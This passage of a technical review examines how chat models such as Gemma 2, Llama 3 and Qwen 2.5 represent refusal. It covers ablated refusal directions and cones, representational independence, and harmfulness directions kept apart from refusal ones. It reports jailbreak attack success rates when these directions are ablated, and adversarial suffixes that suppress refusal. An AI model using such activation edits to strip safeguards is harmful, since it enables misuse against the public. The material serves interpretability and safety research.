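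The prescribed replies come from the model itself. The experimenters ablated the model's difference-in-means direction and recorded its answers to harmful requests. They also added the same direction and recorded its refusals of harmless ones. The search is not given the direction itself, but it learns to reproduce that direction's effects.

They ran the search on seven models from three families. The table compares the new direction with the difference-in-means direction from the same layer. For each direction, it gives the attack success rate on JailbreakBench under ablation, in per cent, and how many points ablation takes off the model's TruthfulQA score.

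| Model | ASR, difference-in-means | ASR, gradient search | TruthfulQA loss, difference-in-means | TruthfulQA loss, gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.6 | 79.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.1 | 76.8 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.7 | 80.3 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 53.1 | 53.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.5 | 67.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.2 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
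| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.2 | 75.7 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The two directions stop refusal about equally well, since the gaps between them are no larger than chance could produce with 100 prompts. The new direction also works under an intervention that the search did not use. Subtracting it at one layer, instead of ablating it, gave an average attack success rate of about 70 per cent over the seven models, compared with 66 per cent for the difference-in-means direction.

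The TruthfulQA losses are smaller in all seven models, by 40 per cent on average. As noted earlier, the loss may occur because contradicting a false premise is a mild form of refusal, or because the difference-in-means direction also carries unrelated information. If another direction stops refusal just as well but causes a smaller loss, that unrelated information probably caused part of the original loss. Either explanation could account for the remaining 1.8 to 4.4 points.

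In Llama 3 8B, the experimenters also varied how much weight the search gave to addition and to ablation. With a reasonable mixture of the two, ablating the resulting direction gave an ASR above 80 per cent. When the search used addition alone, ablation gave an ASR of only 20 per cent. So a direction fitted only to cause refusal may be sufficient for refusal but mostly unnecessary for it.

The search also shows that the older procedure can make refusal directions look scarcer than they are. In Qwen 2.5 7B, only one difference-in-means candidate from any layer or token position both caused refusal when added and left harmless replies nearly unchanged when ablated. Most of the others changed harmless replies too much. Gradient descent can start at any layer and optimize for a direction without that side effect.

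### From one direction to a cone

To look for more than one direction at a time, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a whole region in which every direction controls refusal. They used N vectors of length one, b₁ to b_N, all at right angles to each other. A refusal cone is the set of their non-negative combinations, leaving out zero:

R_N = { λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : every λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

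In two dimensions, this is the quarter of a plane between two perpendicular arrows, and in three, it is the space inside the corner of a room. Negative coefficients are excluded because they would make the vectors' effects oppose each other. If adding b₁ and adding b₂ each increase refusal, adding b₁ − b₂ may do nothing.

The search adjusts all the vectors together and makes them orthogonal again after each step. It computes the error for the vectors themselves and for directions sampled from the space between them, because the directions in between may not work even if the vectors do. To test a finished cone, the experimenters randomly drew 256 directions from it, ablated each one separately, and measured the ASR. The claim that every direction in a cone works is therefore based on a fairly large sample.

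"The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models" reports cones of up to five dimensions in all the models it tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. This is strong evidence against a single refusal direction, because even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, some at right angles to each other.

As a cone gains dimensions, the least effective of the directions sampled from it becomes less effective. The decline is marked at five dimensions in Gemma 2 2B, and in the Qwen 2.5 family it starts at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. The experimenters suggest that larger models have more room for separate directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 coordinates in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model. That is plausible, but the models also differ in depth and training, and the experimenters did not separate these factors. The comparison covers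 four sizes of Qwen, two of Gemma and one Llama model, so a difference in cone size could not be attributed to the model family.

Causing refusal was easier than stopping it. In the Qwen models, adding nearly any direction from the high-dimensional cones made the model refuse harmless requests, even in cones where ablating many of the directions worked poorly. The size of a model's refusal cone therefore depends on whichever half of the definition is harder to meet, which in these experiments was ablation.

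The number of dimensions found also depends on the search. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that other regions that control refusal may exist, and they suggest that cones may stop growing because the algorithm cannot find another suitable vector. Five dimensions is therefore a lower bound. It is also a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions, so the result is compatible with the view that only a few dimensions control refusal.

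A further experiment tested whether the directions in a cone do different things. The experimenters drew several directions from the four-dimensional cone of Gemma 2 2B and, for each harmful request, kept the reply from whichever direction worked best. For comparison, they ablated one fixed direction and sampled the same number of replies. Using several directions got more requests answered when there were few attempts, but this advantage disappeared when there were many. The advantage was larger for cones of higher dimension, up to four. They conclude that the directions capture complementary aspects of how the model refuses.

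### Why right angles do not mean independence

Two directions at right angles might seem to be separate controls. If r and v are perpendicular unit vectors, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx

But this holds only where the ablation happens. Later layers take the altered activation as input, so their output may change too. Suppose an activation has components 2 along v and 1 along r, and the next layer adds the component along v to the component along r, making it 3. If the experimenter has ablated v, the layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 1. Ablating v has therefore reduced the later component along r, even though the two directions are perpendicular.

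In real models, ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful requests. Ablating either one reduced the other's cosine similarity with the activations in later layers. They saw similar interactions in other models with a different set of requests.

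They therefore propose a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ have representational independence over a set of layers if, at every layer l in the set,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, μ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with λ ablated, μ)

Here "with μ ablated" means that the experimenter has ablated μ at every earlier layer as well, so the condition also covers effects that pass through the network. Meeting the condition is not enough to make a direction a refusal direction, because a direction that the model does not use would hardly disturb anything else and so could come close to meeting it. The directions of interest meet the condition and also control refusal.

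To find independent directions, the researchers added a penalty to the error for any change in these cosines. They looked first for a direction independent of the difference-in-means direction, then for one independent of both, and so on. Results varied a lot between runs, so they trained several candidates each time and kept the best. They found several independent directions whose ablation gave attack success rates well above those of random directions, though the rate declined as the list grew. The decline could mean that a model has only a few independent refusal directions, or that each new constraint makes the search harder.

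In Gemma 2 2B, they then ablated several of the independent directions at once. The ASR rose with each added direction, exceeded that of the difference-in-means direction once there were four, and rose more slowly after that. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did no better than ablating one. They take this contrast as evidence that the independent directions control different aspects of refusal, rather than reflecting a single mechanism in different ways. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) also found that ablating several directions suppressed refusal better than ablating one. They obtained their directions with a self-organising map, a network that groups similar activations.

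### How one readout can produce many directions

This evidence is not enough to infer many mechanisms from many directions. The earlier toy model that refuses when a + b exceeds 2.5 has many refusal directions but only one mechanism. A simpler toy model, also not taken from these studies, shows that one mechanism can produce additive effects as well. Its activations have two coordinates, and it refuses whenever the first exceeds 3, regardless of the second. A harmful request gives the activation (4,0) and a harmless one gives (1,0). The model computes refusal from a single number, or readout, which corresponds to the single direction (1,0).

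Two other directions, (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2, are at right angles to each other. Ablating the first from the harmful activation gives (2,−2), and ablating the second gives (2,2). The first coordinate is 2 in both cases, and it is 2 or less after ablating any direction between them, so the model answers. The harmless activation stays below the threshold under all these ablations, so the model still answers harmless requests. The harmful and harmless activations are 3 apart, and adding a vector of length 3 along either direction raises the harmless activation's first coordinate to about 3.12, which makes the model refuse.

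This model has a two-dimensional refusal cone with additive effects. Ablating one diagonal reduces the first coordinate from 4 to 2, and ablating both reduces it to 0.

The example extends to larger cones. Suppose N perpendicular directions share the readout equally, so that each has a squared cosine of 1/N with it. If the readout is m on a harmful request and the threshold is θ, ablating one of them stops refusal when

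m(1 − 1/N) ≤ θ

With m = 4 and θ = 3, ablating one direction leaves 2.67 in three dimensions, 3 in four and 3.2 in five, so ablation works throughout a four-dimensional cone but fails at the edges of a five-dimensional one. That limit depends entirely on the chosen numbers, but the pattern is more general. Ablation gets weaker as the cone gains dimensions, and it fails first at the edges because directions inside the cone overlap more with the readout. Wollschläger and colleagues observed both effects in real models. The formula does not include model width, so it does not predict that wider models have larger cones. But real directions must also leave harmless replies unchanged, which may be easier in a wider model.

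One readout can also explain why different directions work for different requests. Suppose the second coordinate varies with the topic, but the model ignores it when deciding whether to refuse. One harmful request gives (4,3) and another gives (4,−3). Ablating (1,1)/√2 moves the first to (0.5,−0.5), which the model answers, but moves the second only to (3.5,−3.5), which it refuses. Ablating (1,−1)/√2 does the reverse. An experimenter who tried each direction on each request would get answers to both requests and might conclude that the directions control complementary mechanisms.

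The joint ablation in Gemma 2 2B is harder to explain. Ablating the difference-in-means direction would remove the whole signal if that direction were exactly the model's only readout, but if the estimate is even slightly off, a combination of other directions can do better. If harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic, difference-in-means will tilt towards the second coordinate. In the toy model, ablating a direction tilted all the way to the diagonal leaves 2, while ablating both diagonals leaves nothing. Difference-in-means directions from different layers come from the same two sets of prompts and probably overlap heavily, so ablating a second one would remove little more. That would explain why combining them did not help, whether the model has one mechanism or several.

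The toy model is a simple case of Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument about steering vectors, since the two diagonals differ only by a vector that has no effect on the model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that researchers need constraints on a model's internal structure as well as tests of its behaviour. Representational independence is such a constraint, so it could in principle distinguish the toy model from a model with two mechanisms.

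### How far the independence test answers this

The two diagonals do fail the strict form of the test, so they are not independent by the definition above. Ablating (1,1)/√2 changes the harmful activation from (4,0) to (2,−2). Its dot product with the other diagonal stays at 2.83 because the diagonals are perpendicular. But the activation becomes shorter, so its cosine with that diagonal rises from 0.71 to 1.

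However, this depends on the toy activation having no other content. If we add a third coordinate with a value of 40 to represent everything else the activation encodes, ablating the first diagonal changes the cosine with the second only from 0.0704 to 0.0705. Both directions are still views of the same readout as before, but an experimenter would see almost no change.

Real activations look more like the second case. Epifantsev and colleagues measured cosines of only about 0.12 between activations and the refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating such a direction shortens the activation, and so raises its cosine with any perpendicular direction, by less than 1 per cent. Perpendicular directions will therefore nearly always look independent at the layer where the ablation happens.

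Tracking the cosines through later layers makes the test more demanding. If a readout in the middle of the network causes later layers to write a refusal signal that overlaps with λ, ablating μ will weaken λ in those layers. The test would detect this effect, which is probably what went wrong with the directions that were only perpendicular. But the search can also satisfy the penalty with directions on which later layers write very little. Two such directions can remain separate until they combine at a common readout.

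The search also leaves out the last tenth of the layers, because applying the penalty close to the output constrained the model's replies too much. Some convergence there is unavoidable, since every route to refusal has to end by making the same few opening words more likely, so the important question is how early the routes converge. A pair of directions can pass the test if they converge late or write their joint result somewhere else. Passing is therefore good evidence that neither direction acts by changing the other within the layers tested, but much weaker evidence that they belong to separate mechanisms.

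The directions are both sufficient and necessary for refusal, which also counts against complete separation. Ablating a direction would not stop refusal if a second mechanism could still produce it, and adding the direction would not cause refusal if a second mechanism were also needed. A direction that passes both tests on the same kind of request more likely carries a signal that the model combines with others before refusing or complying.

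Another possibility is that separate mechanisms handle different requests. Ablating one would then get some requests answered, and ablating several would get more, as happened in Gemma 2 2B. The natural test is to look for selective effects. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports selective effects for two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that directions for different kinds of refusal have much the same effect when added, even though ablation leaves several components behind. Selective effects are more informative than additive ones, but one readout can produce them too, as the requests at (4,3) and (4,−3) show.

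A more decisive experiment would hold the suspected readout fixed. In the toy model, ablating a diagonal and then restoring the first coordinate to 4 makes the model refuse again, whatever the second coordinate is. If refusal had two mechanisms, restoring one number would not always bring it back. This test is harder in a real model because the experimenter has to find the readout first. The affine edits by Marshall and colleagues came close to this test and did not give full control of refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues report no equivalent test for their cones.

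They do acknowledge that optimising all their directions on the same target replies may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Since those targets came from adding and ablating the difference-in-means direction, the search rewarded any new direction for making the model respond as it does under the old one. This favours directions that feed into whatever the old direction already controls. A search with more varied targets might find mechanisms that this one missed, so the count of mechanisms could be too high or too low.

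It is also unclear how much the model uses these directions in normal operation. To check that text can affect one of them, the experimenters trained adversarial suffixes partly to lower the activations' cosine similarity with the first independent direction. The suffixes lowered it substantially and got 36 per cent of harmful requests answered, about the same as ablating that direction. Text can therefore affect the direction, but the suffixes were also trained to draw out an agreeable reply, so the lower cosine similarity may not be what reduced refusal. The evidence is better for the difference-in-means direction, because the suffix that Arditi and colleagues tested lowered the cosine similarity with that direction without being trained to do so.

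### Directions that appear during safety training

Another way to count directions is to look at what changes when a model learns to refuse. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B, which already refuses many plainly harmful requests, to resist jailbreaks. They used 1,300 harmful prompts, some disguised by known jailbreak methods, and 1,300 harmless ones. The average harmfulness of the model's replies to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

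They recorded activations at each layer before and after this training, and fitted the map Wx + b that best predicted the new activation from the old one, x. If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I. The difference W − I therefore describes how the change depends on the input. A standard decomposition splits it into perpendicular directions with sizes σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the effective rank is the number of directions needed to account for a chosen share τ of the change:

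k = the smallest r for which (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 of 32, and returned to 1 at the last layer. With preference optimisation, it kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest this is because preference training uses pairs of replies and leads to more varied output. What each model was trained to do may matter more. According to their appendix, the supervised version learned to label prompts as safe or unsafe, while the preference version learned to prefer refusals that it could actually give. The single direction at the end of the supervised model may therefore partly represent the label. The preference-trained model, in which the change did not narrow to one direction, is better evidence about refusal itself.

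The researchers call the largest direction in each layer dominant. In the later layers, the dominant direction predicted well whether the model would refuse, and removing the one at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's refusals. To interpret the smaller directions, the researchers traced each one back to the words in the prompt that contributed most to it. One at layer 14 responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional" and worked against the dominant direction of layer 25. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks, and supported that dominant direction. When the researchers removed a third, the model stopped refusing prompts made by one jailbreak method but still refused those made by the others.

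Each direction in a refusal cone controls refusal in general, while these smaller directions carry information about how a request is worded, which then affects refusal. "Refusal has many directions" is true in both cases, but in Llama 3.1 8B it mostly means that the decision to refuse has many inputs. The third direction's selective effect is a better reason to call it distinct than a right angle to the other directions would be.

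Pan and colleagues tested whether the smaller directions affect refusal through the dominant one by suppressing most of the smaller directions and leaving the dominant one alone. Refusal fell, and the component along the dominant direction changed, so the smaller directions do influence it. But the component moved away from its value for harmless prompts. If refusal weakened simply because the dominant signal moved towards its harmless value, the component should have moved the other way. Suppressing so many directions at once may have pushed the activations outside their normal range, or the model may also use the smaller directions in a way that bypasses the dominant one.

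They also compared the new directions with an older kind of probe direction, fitted to distinguish refusals from compliant replies. The best of the first 100 directions in each layer predicted refusal about as well as the probe did, yet all of them had cosines near zero with the probe direction. They inferred that the probe direction is a mixture of many safety-related directions. This inference depends on how close to zero the cosines are. A hundred perpendicular directions with cosines of 0.1 would together account for the whole probe direction, since 100 × 0.1² = 1. With cosines of 0.01, they would account for only 1 per cent of its squared length, and the rest would come from something else.

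Overall, the supervised model looks more like the one-readout example than like a set of separate mechanisms, with several early signals contributing to one late direction. The preference-trained model fits that picture less well. Pan and colleagues repeated the preference training on Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral's Ministral 8B, but they report only how well those two models learned to resist jailbreaks, so their evidence about directions comes from one Llama model.

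## Separating the judgment of harm from the decision to refuse

Pan and colleagues' smaller directions carried information about a request that then affected whether the model refused it. Harmfulness is the most obvious example, but harm and refusal vary together in the prompts used to find the original refusal direction. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by also using harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and concluded that these models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions and at different tokens.

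### Reading activations before and after the template

Zhao and colleagues first removed the chat template's post-instruction tokens from the end of the prompt. On AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 100 to 85.3 per cent in Llama 2, from 96 to 58.9 per cent in Llama 3, and from 98 to 81.3 per cent in Qwen2. They suggest that the models may not form a refusal signal until they process these tokens.

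That is too strong, since more than half of the refusals survived in every model. Removing the template may also lower the refusal count for a reason unrelated to where a signal is stored. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's text instead of replying to it, and the researchers' list of refusal phrases would count the result as acceptance. Still, the drop is a good reason to compare activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last template token.

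### What misjudged requests reveal

At each layer and each of the two positions, the researchers averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then scored other activations by which average they resembled more:

s(h) = cos(h, μ(refused harmful)) − cos(h, μ(accepted harmless))

A positive score puts h in the refused-harmful cluster, and a negative score puts it in the accepted-harmless one. For most requests, the score doesn't show whether the clusters reflect harm or refusal, because the model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones. We can separate the two with requests that the model misjudges. For example, Llama 3 refused "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about finance. This question should have a negative score if activations cluster by harm, and a positive score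 if they cluster by refusal. For a harmful request that the model accepts, the predictions are reversed.

At the last token of the request, the average scores in all three models reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last template token, they reflected whether the model refused. The refusal pattern appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 is less capable and needs more layers to decide whether to refuse, but they did not test this. They also tried neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where the scores separated both kinds of misjudged request by harm in every model.

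Individual requests vary a lot around the averages. The researchers later used the score at the last request token, averaged over layers, to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The table gives the percentage of misjudged requests that this method classified correctly.

| Model | Harmless requests that the model refused | Harmful requests that the model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 93.9 |
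| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6 | 54.6 |

In Qwen2, the score at this token follows harm more than refusal. It classified 54.6 per cent of the accepted harmful requests as harmful, but only 8.4 per cent of the refused harmless ones. If it followed refusal, the second figure would be larger. But it still classified nearly half of the accepted harmful requests as harmless, and the separation is clear only in Llama 2.

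The choice of requests is also a concern. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but the models accepted very few requests from those collections, so the researchers also took accepted ones from SORRY-Bench. Their appendix also suggests that, for the last request token, they counted requests that a model accepts only when the template is missing. If so, the accepted harmful requests differed between the two positions, which could explain part of the change in their scores.

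The refused harmless requests are better evidence. They all came from XSTest, a collection of harmless questions with alarming words such as "kill". The accepted-harmless cluster also contained XSTest questions, so similar wording should have brought the refused ones closer to that cluster. But at the last template token, they were closer to the refused-harmful cluster.

One contrary result comes from *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), which reports that in a replication of Arditi and colleagues' method, wrongly refused requests overlapped with answered ones at layer 11. If this also happens at the last template token in other models, the clustering by refusal is less general than Zhao and colleagues' results from three models suggest.

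### The harmfulness direction and its angle to refusal

The harmfulness direction is the difference-in-means between harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request:

v(harm) = μ(harmful, last request token) − μ(harmless, last request token)

v(refusal) = μ(refused, last template token) − μ(accepted, last template token)

The harmful requests in the first formula are mainly ones the model refused, and the harmless ones are ones it accepted. The two formulas therefore use much the same contrast between prompts and differ mainly in where they read the activations. The calculation alone does not separate harm from refusal, so the name "harmfulness direction" has to be justified by the clustering and by what the direction does.

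In Llama 2, the average cosine between the two directions was about 0.1. The refusal direction had an average cosine of 0.57 with the activations of new requests that the model refused and −0.14 with those of requests that it accepted. By comparison 0.1 is low, though these values are between a direction and an activation rather than between two directions. Two random directions in Llama 2 7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so the overlap is small but probably not due to chance.

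Directions taken from different tokens can have a low cosine even if they represent the same concept, because a model could store the same fact along one direction at the end of the request and along another in the template. A follow-up paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), shows how much the position matters in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The harmfulness direction at the last request token had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later position. When both directions came from the last request token, the cosine was 0.977.

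Reblitz-Richardson discounts the 0.977 because the two directions came from overlapping sets of prompts, so their similarity is nearly tautological. The 0.16 also needs caution, since a change of position could lower the cosine even if the concept stayed the same. Harmful and harmless requests were well separated in this model, at 5.01 standard deviations apart along the harmfulness direction. If both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 0.6 per cent of requests.

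The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it throughout two models in *HARC*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and dropped in the late layers. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, rising only modestly in the middle and more sharply at layer 28.

They also compared one layer from each of five model families. The two directions were most separate in Llama and Gemma and least separate in Mistral and Qwen. However, they chose each layer with a score that rewards separation, so the comparison does not show how separate the directions usually are. Qwen's low ranking is also hard to reconcile with its cosines, which are below 0.17 in most layers. The results are better evidence that the angle varies with depth than that it differs systematically between families.

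### Adding harmfulness to ordinary requests

If a model refuses because it judges a request harmful, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests should cause refusals. Zhao and colleagues added it to every token of the request, one layer at a time. In Llama 3, refusal rose to 94 per cent at the best layer, layer 9, compared with 100 per cent for the refusal direction at layer 11. The harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction in Llama 2, where its best layer was 9, and in Qwen2, where its best layer was about 13.

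The researchers propose that models use the harmfulness signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal is not always enough. This is consistent with Siu and colleagues' finding that a contrast in harm alone gave a working refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B but not in Qwen2.5-72B. In both studies, harm affected refusal more in a Llama 3 model than in a Qwen model. But Llama 2 behaved more like Qwen2 here, so the difference is not simply between the Llama and Qwen families.

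The high rate in Llama 3 may also have arisen because the harmfulness vector contained a substantial component along the refusal direction. Steering worked best at layers 9 and 11, close to the layer where Chua and colleagues found the greatest overlap between the two directions in the closely related Llama 3.1. Repeating the experiment with the refusal component removed would show how much harmfulness contributes to refusal by itself.

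### The reply-inversion test

On ordinary requests, steering a model to see more harm and steering it to be more inclined to refuse both produce refusals, so the results can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task, reply inversion, in which the two lead to opposite answers. Each prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether the request could cause harm. The model must reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A request that seems harmful therefore calls for "Certainly", which typically begins a helpful reply, while "No" resembles a refusal.

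The test proceeds as follows:

1. Give the model a harmless request in this form. Its normal answer is "No".
2. Add a direction to the activations and see whether the answer changes to "Certainly".
3. Give the model a harmful request in the same form. Its normal answer is "Certainly".
4. Subtract the direction and see whether the answer changes to "No".

The two interpretations of a direction predict different answers:

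| Intervention | If the direction represents harm | If the direction represents refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Add it to a harmless request | "Certainly" | "No" |
| Subtract it from a harmful request | "No" | "Certainly" |

In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests did the reverse. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not produce "No". The researchers report similar results for Llama 3 and for other wordings of the question.

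The table's two predictions for the refusal direction are both that nothing changes, so a vector with no effect would also satisfy them. Subtracting the direction from harmless requests was more informative, because it tended to produce "Certainly". The direction therefore affects answers in this task, and in the way we would expect if it controlled whether the reply sounds like a refusal. If it represented harm, subtracting it from a harmless request should have made "No" even more likely.

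The researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the template, because it had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they applied it to the request alone. The main comparison therefore varies both the direction and where it is applied. The test on the request alone is a useful control, because at the same tokens the harmfulness direction changed the model's answers and the refusal direction hardly did.

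Another experiment in the same paper computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of several tokens and applied each one at the same place, before the question. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the last token of the request had the strongest effect on the answers. This is good evidence that the token where the direction is computed matters, and that the direction from the end of the request is closer to what these models use to answer a question about harm.

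### A replication that failed its control

Reblitz-Richardson ran reply inversion on two newer models. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed 33 per cent of the judgments in Qwen2.5-14B and 23 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are hard to interpret on their own, because adding any large vector may disrupt a model enough to change its answers. The natural control is to add random vectors of the same length.

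Reblitz-Richardson later ran this control on Llama 3.1 8B and described it in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026). The test used 100 items and 20 random directions at layer 12, and pushed the activation by half its length and by its full length. The harmfulness direction changed no answers at either length, and it moved the model's preference the wrong way, towards "safe". Random directions weakened the model's preferences until many answers flipped. Among the close calls, which made up most of the items, the 95th percentile of the random directions' flip rates was 61 per cent at half length and 83 per cent at full length.

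The control shows that the share of flipped answers is a poor measure of whether a direction represents harm. Reblitz-Richardson therefore withdrew the causal claim for Llama 3.1 and rested it on Qwen2.5-14B. But the same control has not been run on Qwen, so its positive result of 33 per cent may not be specific to the harm direction and does not count as a successful replication.

The failure does not directly refute Zhao and colleagues' results, which came from different models and used the difference-in-means vector at its original length. Adding a vector as long as the whole activation can easily take a model outside its normal range. But their main comparison also lacks random vectors of matched length, since it compares the harmfulness direction with the refusal direction. Their best evidence that the effect is specific comes from comparing harmfulness directions for different kinds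 of harm.

### Harmfulness varies more by topic than refusal does

The researchers computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each risk category in CatQA, a collection of harmful questions sorted by topic. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for the other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. Harmfulness directions also varied by category in Llama 3 and Llama 2, though least in Llama 2.

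They then took harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, and subtracted different harmfulness directions from them in the reply-inversion task. The direction for the same category changed the answer to "No" every time, as did the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning did so in only 32 per cent of cases, and the average of all the category directions in 52 per cent. Each figure comes from the best layer for that direction. If the vectors were only disrupting the model, we would not expect their effects to differ this much unless their lengths also differed a lot. So in Qwen2 the test result seems to depend at least partly on the content of the direction.

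Some of the variation may come from topic rather than harm. The activation at a request's last token carries information about the topic, so comparing violent requests with everyday instructions gives a vector that reflects both violence and harm. Comparing the violent requests with harmless ones about violence would come closer to isolating harm. The template tokens are identical for every request, which may be one reason the directions measured there look more alike.

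The classifier from the clustering experiment had the same difficulty with new topics. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions recognised only 20 to 53 per cent of the unsafe examples, depending on the category. Adding a few examples from the category to the harmful cluster raised this to between 83 and 96 per cent. The Llama 2 version recognised about 80 per cent or more in every category without these additions. In the two newer models, a single harmfulness direction therefore only roughly summarises several more specific ones, and it depends on the prompts used to compute it, as the refusal direction does.

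### Two refusal directions or two stages

The harmfulness direction can cause refusal, but the reply-inversion results fit better with a single two-stage process than with two independent ways to refuse. Suppose that a model first computes how harmful a request is, H, and then a tendency to refuse, R, which rises with H. Raising either one would make the model refuse an ordinary request. When asked whether the request is harmful, the model would answer based on H, so raising H would produce "Certainly", while raising R would only make "No" more likely.

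Jailbreaks also suggest that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes and role-playing templates generally lowered the refusal score, while the harmfulness score often stayed high. Persuasive rewordings sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness scores of those requests. Similarly, in an example from Arditi and colleagues, Llama 3 8B still identified the same requests as ones it should reject after its refusal direction was removed.

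However, R must have inputs other than H, such as alarming words, because the harmless XSTest questions produced a refusal signal without a harmfulness signal. Chua and colleagues report a result in Llama 3.1 8B that is harder to explain. Prompts from PAIR, an automated method that rewrites requests, lowered the component along the harmfulness direction at layer 27 but raised the one along the refusal direction, and the model still complied. The rise may have been too small to cause refusal, or the direction at that layer may not track the final decision well.

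*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) provides some evidence about how training produces the two stages. It reports that early attention layers expose information about harm, and that a probe can already detect harmfulness in base models. In the chat versions, the MLPs write a refusal signal that is stronger and more specific to harmful prompts. Separate harm and refusal features found with sparse autoencoders are also consistent with two stages.

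Reblitz-Richardson studied OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and compared the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction with the chat model's refusal direction, both at the last template tokens. Their cosine was 0.155, about twice the 95th percentile for random directions with the same covariance. The base model's direction still leaves most of the refusal direction unexplained.

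This qualifies Arditi and colleagues' inference that fine-tuning reuses an existing representation. A base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts can differ along the chat model's refusal direction even if that direction accounts for only a small part of the difference. In OLMo-3, at least, chat training seems to have built most of the refusal direction, while drawing on information about harm that was already in the base model. The inputs to the refusal stage may also differ between model families.

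These findings don't overturn the original claim, but they make it more plausible that the refusal direction represents a later tendency to decline than a judgment that the request is harmful. If so, Gemma 7B could have called yoga risky under steering without representing the request as harmful.

It is still unclear whether the model decides from a single number. One could test this directly by adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request while holding the component along the refusal direction at its original value. If the model answered, harmfulness would be acting through the refusal direction, and the two would be stages of one process. If it refused, harmfulness would have another route to refusal. Zhao and colleagues leave the path between the two tokens to future work and describe their result as an existence proof that the two concepts are separable.

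## Directions and features for different kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. A user may ask a model to transcribe a recording it cannot hear, to "fix this" without saying what, or to describe its childhood. If one direction controls refusal in general, it should control these refusals too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using eleven sets of prompts that models should, or often do, decline.

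Seven of the sets concern content that a safety policy might rule out. They include a general safety set from the WildGuard collection, sets on hate speech and crime, and one from XSTest meant to capture over-refusal. The other four, which the researchers call ill-posed, contain requests that are incomplete, have no definite answer, exceed the model's abilities or treat the model as a person.

### How far apart the directions are

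For each set, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction near the end of the chat template from 32 prompts that should be refused and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions are typically 0.4 to 0.6 but vary widely. The directions for hate speech and crime are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.92, while those for the WildGuard safety set and incomplete requests are nearly perpendicular, at 0.13. The cosine between the XSTest and incomplete-request directions is −0.06. Fresh draws of 32 prompts from one category gave directions with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

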